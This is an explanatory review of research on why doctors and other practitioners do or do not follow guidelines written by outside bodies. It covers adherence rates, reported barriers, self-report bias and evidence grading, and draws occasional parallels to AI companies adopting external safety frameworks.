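# How practitioners adopt safety guidelines written by outsiders, and what drives their buy-in

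## What does it mean to adopt a guideline written by outsiders?

A guideline is a written set of recommendations on how to do a piece of professional work. Doctors receive many of them, such as those on which vaccines an infant should get and at what age. Some guidelines are binding, while others leave the decision to the professional. Guidelines for artificial intelligence are newer. One example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

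Guidelines often come from external bodies, which are organisations that do not employ the people who should follow them, such as ministries, professional societies and standards institutes. The American Academy of Pediatrics is an external body for a paediatrician in private practice, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology is one for an engineer at an AI company. Neither can dismiss a professional who ignores its advice, so adoption depends largely on whether the professional accepts it.

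Buy-in is a practitioner's view that a guideline is right and worth following. *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, a survey of 260 Dutch general practitioners, found high buy-in for their profession's national guidelines. Of those surveyed, 97% agreed that the guidelines are useful sources of advice, and 94% believed that they rest on sound and sufficient evidence. An AI engineer who thinks outside testers should probe every new model for dangerous abilities has buy-in for a guideline that recommends such testing, even if her team has never arranged any.

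Adherence is the share of relevant occasions on which practitioners do what the guideline recommends, and researchers should measure it from records or observation where they can. If a guideline calls for outside testing before each major release, and a company does this for six releases out of ten, its adherence is 60%. When a guideline has several steps, the figure can depend heavily on whether they are counted separately or together. *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines*, a review, describes a Ugandan study of three steps that birth attendants should take to prevent heavy bleeding after delivery. Attendants carried out the individual steps in 62% to 77% of cases, but all three in only 34%. Relevant occasions should also exclude cases that the guideline does not fit. *Beyond the threshold*, an article on the use of evidence in practice, warns that a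 study which counts only overt compliance will record a failure when a doctor consults a guideline and rightly judges that it does not fit the patient.

### Why effective practices stay unused

Implementation science is the study of how practices that work, or that people believe work, come into routine use, and why they often do not. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI*, an essay from a non-profit that evaluates development programmes, traces the field to repeated failures of effective interventions once they left the research setting. The essay's example is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of salt, sugar and water for people with diarrhoea. The mixture worked, but clinics preferred intravenous drips, mothers wanted to stop the diarrhoea rather than replace the lost fluid, and distribution was weak. Uptake improved after programmes trained mothers and community health workers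 to prepare the solution themselves.

Medical guidelines have had the same problem. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report from a US advisory body, cites a study by McGlynn and colleagues in which adults in 12 American metropolitan areas received the recommended care 54.9% of the time. The report's committee concluded that distributing guidelines alone has little effect on what practitioners do.

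IDinsight wants to use these methods to study whether midwives, teachers and the systems around them can make good use of an AI tool. The medical research on guidelines is a closer parallel to a separate problem, which is whether the people who build AI systems follow safety guidelines written by outsiders.

### From hearing of a guideline to following it

Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (1996), in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*, proposed that a doctor passes through four stages on the way to following a guideline. Freed, Pathman and colleagues (1998), in *Adopting Immunization Recommendations*, later described each stage more fully:

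- Awareness: the doctor learns that the guideline exists.
- Agreement: the doctor understands the reasoning and approves of it. Buy-in belongs here.
- Adoption: the doctor endorses the recommendation to patients and prepares to change the way the practice works.
- Adherence: the patients consistently receive what the guideline recommends.

Pathman and his co-authors tested the model on recommendations to vaccinate every infant against hepatitis B and to use a newer, "acellular" vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses against whooping cough. They posted questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine US states, and 66.2% replied.

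| Stage | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Acellular whooping cough vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreement | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adoption | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adherence | 30.1% | 35.2% |

The two recommendations ended up with similar levels of adherence but lost doctors at different steps. For whooping cough, the percentage of doctors remaining fell by roughly a quarter to a third at each step after awareness. For hepatitis B, nearly all doctors knew of the recommendation and most had adopted it, but at least three in five of those who adopted it did not go on to vaccinate regularly. A campaign to persuade doctors to accept the hepatitis B recommendation would therefore have addressed the wrong problem, or at least the smaller one.

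The hepatitis B recommendation also broke the expected order, since more doctors adopted it than agreed with it. About 11% of all the doctors had adopted it without agreeing with it, which Freed and colleagues attributed to pressure from parents and the norms of the local medical community. The model still fitted 87.9% of doctors at every step for hepatitis B and 90.6% for whooping cough, so the sequence describes most doctors fairly well.

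When doctors must pass through several stages to follow a guideline, modest losses at each stage can compound into low adherence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a health ministry issues a guideline to 1,000 doctors and 85% of them hear of it (850). Of those, 80% agree with it (680), 75% of those who agree adopt it (510), and 70% of the adopters follow it consistently (357). Adherence is only 36%, though no stage lost more than 30% of the doctors who reached it. If the ministry then persuaded every doctor who had heard of the guideline and the other rates stayed the same, adherence would rise to about 45%, so more than half of the doctors would still not follow it. Freed and colleagues made the same point with higher rates. If 95% of doctors pass each of the four steps, adherence is about 80%, which may be too low to stop a disease from spreading.

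The percentages in the table have two weaknesses. They count doctors, whereas adherence in the strict sense counts occasions, and they all come from questionnaires, even the figure for adherence. Freed, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Pediatrician and Family Physician Agreement with and Adoption of Universal Hepatitis B*, analysed agreement and adoption in the same survey and conceded that only a review of patients' charts could establish what the doctors did. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System*, a more recent study that borrows the four stages, distinguishes more firmly between what a questionnaire can measure, which is awareness, agreement and adoption (which it defines as the intention to use a practice), and adherence, which has to be observed.

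### A catalogue of possible influences

The four stages describe where practitioners drop out, but not why. To explain this, researchers often use the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR). Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009) assembled it from 19 earlier theories and models in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*. The framework has been cited more than 10,000 times, according to *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) revised it in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*. The current version has 48 constructs, which are named factors that a researcher can ask about or measure, and 19 subconstructs.

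The constructs fall into five domains, which the hepatitis B recommendation can illustrate. The *innovation* is what people are trying to put into use, here the vaccination of every infant. The *outer setting* is the world around the organisation, including laws, funding and public pressure, for example a state rule that children need the vaccine to enter school. The *inner setting* is the organisation itself, including its culture, staffing and equipment, for example a clinic's system for recording vaccinations. *Individuals* covers the people involved, their roles, and whether they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to fill those roles. The *implementation process* is the work of getting the innovation into use, such as planning the change, training the nurses and checking the results.

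Two constructs in the framework's innovation domain apply directly to guidelines from outside. "Innovation Source" is the degree to which the group that developed or visibly sponsored the innovation is "reputable, credible, and/or trustable". "Innovation Evidence Base" is the degree to which robust evidence supports the innovation's effectiveness. Users of the framework asked whether such definitions refer to the facts or to what practitioners believe about them, and Damschroder and colleagues replied that respondents' answers will probably mix the two. The ambiguity matters because practitioners may distrust the excellent trials behind one guideline and accept without question the thin evidence behind another. "Perceived evidence quality" refers to how sound practitioners think the research behind a guideline is.

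The framework treats the content of an outside guideline as an innovation, but it also lists professional groups' guidelines in the outer setting, alongside legislation and accreditation standards, as something that can support a change. A practitioner might therefore follow a guideline because its content is convincing or because an official recommendation gives the practice standing. A survey that asks only about the content will miss the second reason.

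CFIR is a list of candidates. In their 2009 paper Damschroder and colleagues described the constructs as "believed to influence" implementation, and wrote that the framework does not specify how they interact. They chose them for the support they had in the literature, for consistent definitions, for ease of measurement, and for agreement with their own experience. Kirk, Kelley and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework*, likewise called it a listing of constructs "thought to influence" implementation. The 2022 revision drew on comments in 59 articles and a survey that 134 authors completed, which is a good way to find out whether a framework is usable and no way at all to find out whether a given factor changes behaviour. (On usability the verdict was mixed: 16% of those who answered found CFIR more complicated than necessary and another 43% found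 it partly so.)

*Universal hepatitis B immunization of infants* (Freed, Bordley and colleagues, 1994), an earlier study of the hepatitis B recommendation, shows how hard it is to establish what causes buy-in. It surveyed doctors three months after a federal advisory committee had issued the recommendation, and 37% of paediatricians agreed with it. Eight months later, after the paediatricians' own professional society had endorsed it, 66% agreed. Their greater trust in the society may explain the rise, but in the meantime they could also have read more about the vaccine, talked to colleagues or heard from parents, and the survey had no comparison group whose society had stayed silent. According to the Institute of Medicine, the features of a guideline, as its users see them, also interact and change, and their effect depends on who the users are and where they work.

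### Attitudes, acts and outcomes

What people say about a guideline, what they do, and whether harm falls are separate facts, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* reports that 92% of doctors at one hospital in Khartoum knew of the guidelines for high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but it put adherence at 38%. Damschroder and colleagues cite broader evidence from a synthesis of 76 studies of health professionals. The most common model in those studies, the Theory of Planned Behaviour, predicts what people do from their attitudes, the expectations of others and their sense of control over the act. It accounted for 31% of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes therefore matter, but most of the variation comes from other factors, such as barriers, which are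 anything that keeps a practitioner from following a guideline, including not knowing about it or lacking time.

Whether following a guideline improves outcomes is just as uncertain. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, an article on turning research into practice, describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between research and better results for patients, starting with the clinician's awareness. Following a recommendation does no good if the recommendation is wrong. A third of the doctors in the hepatitis B survey worried that the vaccine might not protect children for long; had they been right, full adherence would have improved health less than the guideline's writers expected. An AI company could likewise run every safety test that an outside guideline recommends and still release a harmful model, because the tests covered the wrong dangers. It could also skip the tests and cause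 no harm, by luck or because it had better methods of its own.

### Individuals and organisations

"Adopt" means different things for individuals and organisations. A doctor adopts a guideline by deciding to follow it. A hospital adopts one by writing it into local policy, and an AI company by signing it. Damschroder and colleagues (2009) describe implementation as the period between an organisation's decision to adopt something and its routine use, so an organisation that has signed a guideline still has to implement it.

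Who decides whether to adopt a guideline depends on the size of the workplace. Freed and colleagues explain that in a practice with one or two doctors, adoption may require little more than ordering a new vaccine and training a few staff. In a large practice, a committee or an insurer often has to approve the change first. Many doctors then adopt it quickly if it is approved, but few or none do if it is refused, whatever they think of it.

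The hepatitis B survey offers limited evidence that an organisation can produce adoption without buy-in. Paediatricians with at least half of their patients in health maintenance organisations, which are insurance plans that manage the care they pay for, had about six times the odds of having adopted the recommendation, but they were no more likely to agree with it. Freed and colleagues suggested that the plans may have dictated the decision, sometimes against the doctors' own opinions. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask who had made the decision. The estimate is also rough, since the data are compatible with anything from about twice to 17 times the odds.

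A guideline's adoption by individuals also needs to be measured separately from its adoption by organisations. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* reports that 76% of survey respondents regularly used a Scandinavian guideline for children with mild head injuries. According to a separate study that it cites, 55% of Swedish hospitals based their local rules on that guideline in whole or in part. Doctors may follow a guideline that their hospital has not adopted. A hospital may also formally adopt a guideline without any change in its doctors' daily work, which sociologists call decoupling.

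AI development looks more like the large practice than the small one. An external framework is a set of AI safety requirements or commitments written wholly or partly by people outside the company. It is usually addressed to the company, and executives decide whether to accept it. The company may then write a company safety policy, its own document on how it will manage severe risks, which engineers and product teams have to turn into tests, delays and release decisions. Those engineers may never have read the external framework, and some may disagree with it. Interviews with them can reveal buy-in but cannot establish whether the company kept its commitments. An executive's signature is not evidence that the people who build the models agree with the framework.

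## How often do professionals follow outside guidelines, and what reasons do they give for not doing so?

The best large-scale evidence on adherence comes from two national studies of medical records, about ten years apart, which put adherence a little above half. The first, *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003), is the source of the 54.9% that the Institute of Medicine cites. Its 439 indicators, based on national guidelines and the medical literature, each name a piece of care that a certain kind of patient should or should not receive, such as a flu vaccine for everyone aged 65 or over. Panels of specialists rated the indicators and kept those they judged valid. Nurses then reviewed two years of records for 6,712 adults and counted how often patients were due a piece of care and how often they received it.

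The definition of an "occasion" varied. A flu vaccine counted once per patient, and any of the patient's doctors could provide it. Recording whether the patient smoked counted once for each doctor, so if only one of a patient's three doctors recorded it, that added one success and two failures. Follow-up after a hospital stay for asthma counted once per stay.

The second study, *CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012), adapted the American design to test the care of 1,154 Australian adults against 522 indicators for 22 conditions. Patients received appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters with health care providers in 2009 and 2010. The eligible encounters exclude about 234,000 to which the indicators did not apply, for instance because a patient with asthma could not safely take the recommended drug.

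Adherence varies so widely by condition and provider that these averages don't describe a typical doctor or a typical guideline. American patients received 78.7% of the recommended care for cataracts but only 10.5% for alcohol dependence. In Australia, the figures ranged from 90% for coronary artery disease to 13% for alcohol dependence. Among the 39 Australian providers with more than 300 eligible encounters each, adherence ranged from 32% to 86%.

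Doctors also give care that guidelines advise against. Schuster, McGlynn and Brook (1998), in *How Good Is the Quality of Health Care in the United States?*, averaged the results of earlier American studies and found that about 30% of people received acute care that was contraindicated, or wrong for their condition. The figure for chronic care was 20%.

### How solid the rates are

Participation was low in both record studies. The American study obtained records for 37% of eligible adults, and 44% of the providers approached in the Australian study agreed to share their records. If the more careful practices were more likely to agree, true adherence in Australia was lower than the reported 57%.

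Other weaknesses push the other way. Australian nurses scored an indicator as failed when the record held no evidence of the care, so a doctor who gave the right advice and did not write it down counted as not having given it. Runciman and colleagues cite an estimate that missing notes exaggerate non-adherence by no more than 10%. For preventive care the problem may be worse. *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* compared patients' charts with checklists from trained actors who played patients, and with doctors' answers to written cases. The charts alone gave a score of 46%, and adding the other two sources raised it to 72%. (Written cases test what a doctor would do, so they may flatter.)

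The indicators used to measure compliance are also open to question. The Australian team sent a draft of them to 319 experts, and 45 replied. None of the 69 approached as general practitioners replied, though one practitioner chosen for his expertise in a single condition sent comments. Yet about two thirds of the encounters the team later scored came from general practices. Some of the failures the study recorded may be reasonable disagreement with standards that almost no general practitioners had checked.

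### The reasons doctors give

Records can show that a doctor did not follow a guideline but rarely show why, so researchers have mostly asked doctors for their reasons. Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) reviewed these studies in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* They searched three databases for English-language work published between January 1966 and January 1998, and added titles from bibliographies, textbooks and experts. Of 5,658 titles, they read 423 in full and kept 76. These articles contained five qualitative studies and 120 surveys, which had asked doctors 293 questions about possible barriers. The researchers excluded doctors' age, sex and specialty because no intervention could change them.

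Cabana and colleagues sorted the answers into seven barriers, following the order in which a guideline is supposed to change what doctors know, then what they think, and finally what they do.

| Stage affected | Barrier | Surveys | Share of doctors reporting it (lowest to highest) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Lack of awareness | 46 | 1% to 84% | 54.5% |
| Knowledge | Lack of familiarity | 31 | 0% to 89% | 56.5% |
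| Attitudes | Lack of agreement with a specific guideline | 33 | 1% to 91% | not given |
| Attitudes | Lack of self-efficacy | 19 | 1% to 65% | 13% |
| Attitudes | Lack of outcome expectancy | 8 | 8% to 90% | 26% |
| Attitudes | Inertia of previous practice | 14 | 23% to 66% | 42% |
| Behaviour | External barriers | 34 | not given | not given |

A doctor may know that a guideline exists but be unfamiliar with what it recommends. Only three surveys measured both awareness and familiarity, and in all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with a guideline than unaware of it.

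The barriers in the attitudes group are easy to confuse. A doctor who lacks agreement may believe that the recommendation does not suit her patients, that its benefits do not justify the cost or discomfort, or that it reduces medicine to following a recipe. She may also doubt the evidence or distrust the authors. A doctor who lacks self-efficacy is not confident that she can do what the guideline asks. For example, she may accept that patients need advice on nutrition but feel unable to give it well. A doctor who lacks outcome expectancy does not believe that following the guideline will achieve anything. Inertia is habit, or a lack of motivation to change.

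Doctors may fail to follow a sound guideline because they don't expect it to work, a barrier called low outcome expectancy. Advice to stop smoking is an example. According to Cabana and colleagues, counselling may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3% to only 5%. This is an enormous benefit across a whole population, but a doctor who counsels 100 smokers will still see about 95 of them carry on smoking, and she can't tell which two of the five who quit did so because of her advice. Most doctors knew of the recommendation to counsel smokers and agreed with it, yet many smokers left the surgery without any advice.

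External barriers can stop even a doctor who knows the guideline, accepts it and feels able to follow it. The patient may refuse, the guideline may be confusing, or the clinic may lack time, staff or money. For example, a hospital without an anaesthetist on duty around the clock may struggle to follow a guideline on reducing planned caesareans.

The review does not support ranking the barriers by their medians and concluding that ignorance matters most, because each median comes from a different set of surveys about different guidelines. Of the 120 surveys, 70 asked about only one type of barrier and none asked about more than five, so a survey that asked only about awareness could not show that the real problem was a shortage of staff. Nearly all the questions also limited respondents to answers the researchers had chosen. Cabana and colleagues list several plausible barriers that no survey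 had asked about, including visits from drug company representatives and fear of standing out among peers.

The review supports the conclusion that barriers depend on the guideline and the place. In 11 of the 17 cases where researchers asked about lack of time, at least 10% of doctors named it as a barrier, but it was not a barrier to referring women for mammograms or to managing fever. Patients can pressure doctors to depart from one guideline and to follow another, as when women ask for a mammogram that the guideline recommends.

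Doctors' answers also depend on whether researchers ask about guidelines in general or a specific one. At least a tenth of doctors disagreed in 41 of 43 cases when the question was about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 when it was about a specific guideline. Doctors who object to guidelines in general may still agree with a specific one.

A more recent survey found similar complaints, which are similarly hard to interpret. Qumseya, Goddard and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to Clinical Practice Guideline Implementation Among Physicians*, questioned 400 doctors at one American university hospital. Of these, 65% named time as a barrier, 62% the number of weak or conditional recommendations, and 61% the complexity of guideline documents. Yet about 85% also agreed that guideline documents were easy to read and access. A document may be readable but still hard to apply, so the 61%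 figure would be a poor basis for simplifying the wording. Only 22% of the doctors who received the survey answered it.

### Being told to do more and being told to do less

Interviews allow doctors to raise matters that no questionnaire lists. General practitioners in Britain, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands have given reasons that fall into six themes:

- They question the guideline, often because the trials behind it studied patients unlike their own.
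- Their experience of real patients, who may have several illnesses at once, conflicts with its recommendations.
- They want to protect their relationship with the patient.
- They feel a professional responsibility not to miss a diagnosis, and some fear being sued.
- They lack time, skills or resources.
- They find the guideline too long or awkwardly presented.

The reasons doctors give depend partly on what the guideline recommends. When it recommends doing something extra, such as offering a new treatment, they talk mostly about practical problems and about fitting the advice to the individual patient. When it recommends that they stop doing something, they talk about the patient they are seeing. A doctor who follows a guideline against a cancer test may have to refuse a frightened patient who has asked for it, and if the patient later turns out to have cancer, the doctor will remember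 refusing. Some doctors said they would find it easier to live with having ignored a guideline than with having missed a diagnosis.

Worry about the relationship with the patient came up in four of the five interview studies on guidelines that discourage an action and in none of the five on guidelines that encourage one. Fear of missing something or being sued followed the same pattern. Ten studies is a small sample, and assigning a guideline to one group or the other is sometimes arbitrary. Advice to switch patients to a cheaper version of a drug, for example, asks the doctor to stop one thing and start another. The pattern is still believable because the two kinds of guideline expose a doctor to different risks. Cabana and colleagues also cite work suggesting that dropping an established practice may be harder than adding a new one. If that is right, more training or more time will do little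 for a guideline that asks doctors to hold back. They may need help with refusing. Interviews suggest that a long and trusting relationship with the patient can help, since it made some doctors more willing to discuss leaving out a test.

### Whether the same reasons recur in cancer care

*Clinicians' attitudes and perceived barriers and facilitators to cancer treatment clinical practice* (Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 15 studies, all on guidelines for active cancer treatment. It grouped the barriers into four themes: the content of guidelines and how up to date they are, the evidence behind them, clinicians' own uncertainty and negative views, and organisational and patient factors. Much of this matches Cabana's list. Cancer specialists also complained of "cookbook medicine", doubted that the recommended treatment would help, and mentioned habit and patients' preferences.

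The differences are mainly organisational. Cancer treatment usually involves several specialists, so a surgeon may be unable to follow a guideline unless a radiotherapy department accepts the patient in time. In one Canadian study of lung cancer guidelines, 31% of clinicians named slow referrals as a barrier and 32% named a lack of support from leaders. The only study from a poorer country, Nigeria, found that clinicians knew the guidelines well but lacked the facilities to follow them.

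In three Australian studies in the review, 33% to 45% of clinicians feared that guidelines would expose them to lawsuits, while 41% to 54% thought that following them would help in court. Bierbaum and colleagues conclude that reported use of cancer guidelines was generally high, but the figures they collected range from 5% to 93%, and many depend on clinicians' accounts of their own practice.

### What doctors report and what they do

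Professionals' own reports overstate how often they follow guidelines. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (1999), Adams, Soumerai and colleagues identified 326 studies of adherence published between 1980 and 1996. By 1995, 41% of new studies relied entirely on clinicians' self-reports. Ten studies also measured the same practices more objectively, for example from charts, prescriptions or visits by actors posing as patients. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 32 of the 37 comparisons these studies allowed, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points.

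Incomplete records explain some of this gap but probably not most of it. Researchers checked what pharmacists in Kenya and Indonesia said about treating diarrhoea against simulated customer visits and drug sales, and found that the pharmacists had overstated their adherence on all four practices measured. Memory may contribute, since people tend to recall events as more recent than they were. Adams and colleagues think the wish to give an acceptable answer matters more. Two of the five exceptions fit this explanation. They came from general practitioners in Pakistan who, according to the researchers, probably did not know the guideline, and so could not have given the approved answer to please an interviewer. The other three came from one study of sexually transmitted diseases and are harder to explain.

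The bias is especially harmful when researchers use self-reports to judge whether a campaign has worked. About 14% of the self-report studies used them this way to evaluate education or training. Adams and colleagues note that a 27-point gap is larger than the improvement many such efforts achieve. A course could raise doctors' reported adherence by teaching them what they should be doing, without changing the care their patients receive.

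If doctors misjudge how often they depart from a guideline, the reasons they give for departing from it are also doubtful. Suppose a doctor believes she follows a guideline 80% of the time but actually follows it 50% of the time. She can explain the 20% of cases she knows about, which are likely to be the ones she thought over, perhaps because the patient was frail or objected to the treatment. She has not noticed the other 30%, so she has no reason to offer for them. If an interviewer then shows her the records, she has to construct an explanation afterwards, and "I had no time" or "my patients are more complicated than that" is easier to say than "I forgot" or "I have always done it this way". She may be sincere, and her patients may really be complicated, but interviews and surveys will tend to overstate deliberate, respectable reasons and understate habit and oversight.

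A barrier that many doctors accurately report may still have little effect on adherence. In a hypothetical group of 100 doctors who each see the same number of patients, 70 say they are short of time and 10 lack the kit for a recommended test. Adherence is 60% among the 90 who have the kit, whether or not they feel rushed, and zero among the 10 who don't, so overall adherence is 54%. Supplying the 10 missing kits could raise it to 60%. Giving the 70 doctors more time would not raise it at all, even though lack of time would be the most common reason in a survey.

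One barrier can also mask another. Cabana and colleagues point out that a reminder system may work well where doctors know and accept a guideline but forget it, and much less well where they have never read it or disagree with it. Asking practitioners for their reasons is a good way to find possible barriers, especially ones that someone can check, such as a missing kit or an absent anaesthetist. But to find out which barrier is reducing adherence, researchers have to remove it and measure what practitioners then do.

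## Does stronger evidence make practitioners accept a guideline?

Doctors who object to a guideline often say that the evidence behind it is weak. Doctors in general follow well-supported recommendations more often than less-supported ones. But in a large Dutch study of doctors' decisions, adherence varied more with whether a recommendation was clear, uncontroversial and easy to fit into existing routines than with the strength of the evidence.

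### How guideline writers grade evidence

Guideline panels usually follow the GRADE method (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rating the evidence and the recommendation separately. More than 110 guideline organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023).

The rating for evidence is its certainty, which can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment, start at low. The panel then considers five possible problems:

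- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws, such as many patients dropping out.
- Imprecision: the studies were too small to pin down the size of the effect.
- Inconsistency: the studies reached different results.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the guideline.
- Publication bias: researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

The panel rates each outcome separately. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) used four trials with 10,815 patients to estimate that the drug baricitinib would cut deaths among patients with severe COVID-19 from 130 to 110 per 1,000. It rated the certainty as high for deaths but only moderate for the need for mechanical ventilation, because that estimate was less precise.

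A recommendation is either strong or weak (also called conditional). It is strong if the panel is confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, so that nearly all well-informed patients would make the same choice. It is weak if most would choose the recommended option but a minority with different values would not. Perfect adherence to a weak recommendation would therefore be a bad sign, because if one informed patient in five would refuse a treatment, a doctor who gives it to everyone is ignoring what some patients want.

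AGREE II is a tool for judging a whole guideline rather than a single recommendation. *An exploration of how guideline developer capacity and guideline implementability influence implementation*, a study protocol, lists the six areas that the original AGREE instrument covered, and AGREE II kept them when it replaced the original in 2010:

- scope and purpose
- stakeholder involvement
- rigour of development, which includes how the authors searched for and used evidence
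- clarity of presentation
- applicability, which includes whether the guideline deals with the costs and obstacles of following it
- editorial independence from funders and from the authors' own interests

A guideline can score well on AGREE II even if most of its recommendations rest on low-certainty evidence, as long as its authors searched carefully and reported their findings honestly.

### A strong recommendation on weak evidence

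Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. MAGICapp, a platform for writing guidelines, gives an example of such an exception in its help page *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*. The WHO strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for patients with avian influenza. Confidence in the drug's effect was low because the evidence came from people with seasonal influenza, a different and usually milder disease. But the panel would have little to regret if the drug later proved useless, because avian influenza killed many patients, no effective alternative existed, and the side effects were tolerable.

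GRADE allows four other exceptions. A panel may strongly recommend against a treatment if its harm is certain but its benefit is not, or if it might cause a catastrophe. A panel may also strongly recommend one treatment over another if the two seem equally good and the second is clearly riskier or more expensive, or if the two are known to be equally good and the second might be riskier or more expensive. People who write AI safety frameworks also have thin evidence and fear severe harm, so they could appeal to the exception for catastrophes.

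Panels can disagree about how strong a recommendation should be even when the evidence is of low certainty in both cases. WHO's *Clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2024), which cover seasonal influenza and new strains that cause severe illness, give only a conditional recommendation for oseltamivir in severe influenza. The *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* rates the evidence on antivirals as low to very low certainty. The two recommendations cover different groups of patients, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the earlier recommendation was clearly labelled "strong" without being well proven.

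Strong recommendations on weak evidence are common. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* and found 151 strong recommendations, 96 of which rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce, but none specified which of GRADE's exceptions for strong recommendations on weak evidence applied. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) counted 354 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence in the guidelines of American heart and cancer societies, and judged that 288 fitted none of the exceptions.

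Some of those 288 are common sense and hardly need a trial, such as the recommendation that doctors assess a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. Panels may also have a worse motive, which is to keep practitioners from ignoring their advice. Chong and colleagues cite guideline writers' concern that practitioners will ignore conditional recommendations. The concern has some basis, since most of the American doctors whom Qumseya and colleagues surveyed named the number of such recommendations as a barrier. But a panel that calls a recommendation strong to get it followed makes the label less informative. Doctors who trust the label will overestimate the evidence, and those who check the evidence may trust the panel less next time.

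### What Dutch doctors did

Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, studied how the features of recommendations related to whether doctors followed them. They chose 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines on topics such as sore throat, diabetes and the contraceptive pill. Four general practitioners judged whether each recommendation had certain features, such as being based on research or vaguely worded. For three months, another 61 general practitioners filled in a form after every consultation to which one of the guidelines applied. They followed the recommendation in 61% of the 12,880 decisions they recorded.

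| Feature of the recommendation | Adherence if present | Adherence if absent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on research evidence | 71.5% | 57.2% | 14.3 |
| Demands a change of routine | 43.9% | 66.6% | 22.7 |
| Vague and not specific | 36.2% | 66.9% | 30.7 |
| Controversial | 35.5% | 67.7% | 32.2 |

The gaps for controversy and vagueness were more than twice the gap for evidence. Grol and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed once the others were taken into account. Controversy, vagueness and a change of routine contributed most, but together they explained only 17% of the variation in adherence. The rest may have come from differences among doctors, patients or workplaces.

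The study was observational, and recommendations with good evidence may also differ from the rest in other ways, so these gaps do not show how much adherence would rise if guideline writers changed one feature. The comparison probably also understates the importance of evidence relative to the other features. The assessors called a recommendation controversial if it clashed with existing norms and values in general practice, which comes close to predicting that doctors will not follow it. Grol and colleagues concede that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already prepared to do. With vague recommendations, it is hard to tell whether a doctor has followed them. Whether research supports a recommendation is more independent of whether doctors follow it, so the 14-point gap for evidence may be more impressive than it looks beside the others.

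The doctors recorded their own decisions, but they did so after each consultation rather than from memory months later. An independent observer who watched four of them found their forms reliable. The judgements about the recommendations were less reliable, as the four assessors agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. The assessors also did not ask the 61 doctors what they thought of the evidence, so the study links adherence to the assessors' judgement of the evidence rather than the doctors' own. It did not measure buy-in.

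Even so, the doctors followed recommendations without research evidence more than half the time. General practitioners also say they mostly want practical qualities in a guideline. In *What is the significance of guidelines in the primary care setting*, a survey of 3,098 German general practitioners, respondents thought it particularly important that guidelines be easy to implement and legally sound.

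### Which evidence doctors trust

For *The factors influencing clinician use of hypertension guidelines in different resource settings*, Golestaneh, Clarke and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 doctors in 14 countries about guidelines for high blood pressure. Some doctors in rich countries rejected a 2017 American guideline that lowered the diagnostic threshold to 130/80 mmHg. One cardiologist thought the evidence "a little bit too slim" and objected to making so large a change on the basis of a single trial.

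A European general practitioner had a different complaint. He or she thought that the Americans had published the guideline too quickly and had not adapted it to general practice, and preferred to stay with the European one. Part of this objection concerns feasibility, which more trials would not settle. (Golestaneh and colleagues write that the objectors were all hospital specialists, which does not fit with their own quotation from a general practitioner.)

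Most of the 17 doctors trusted international guidelines more than national or local ones. They valued the rigorous trials behind international guidelines and the regular updates. All the doctors from low-income and lower-middle-income countries said their national guidelines were often outdated or did not exist. A few preferred national guidelines because a national body had adapted them to local conditions.

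The preference for international guidelines may be less common among doctors outside this study. The researchers recruited through the organisers of a worldwide blood pressure campaign started by the International Society of Hypertension, and seven of the 17 doctors interviewed had helped to write hypertension guidelines. Doctors with international contacts may think better of international guidelines than rural doctors without such contacts. The researchers also asked only for opinions and did not check which guidelines the doctors used with their patients.

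Trust becomes more important when guidelines disagree. *EBM in primary care* (Calderón, Sola and colleagues, 2011) reports on eight focus groups with 67 Spanish family doctors about evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing care on systematic reviews of research. One doctor did not know which of two contradictory American guidelines to believe, because their writers called both evidence-based and gave their recommendations the top grade.

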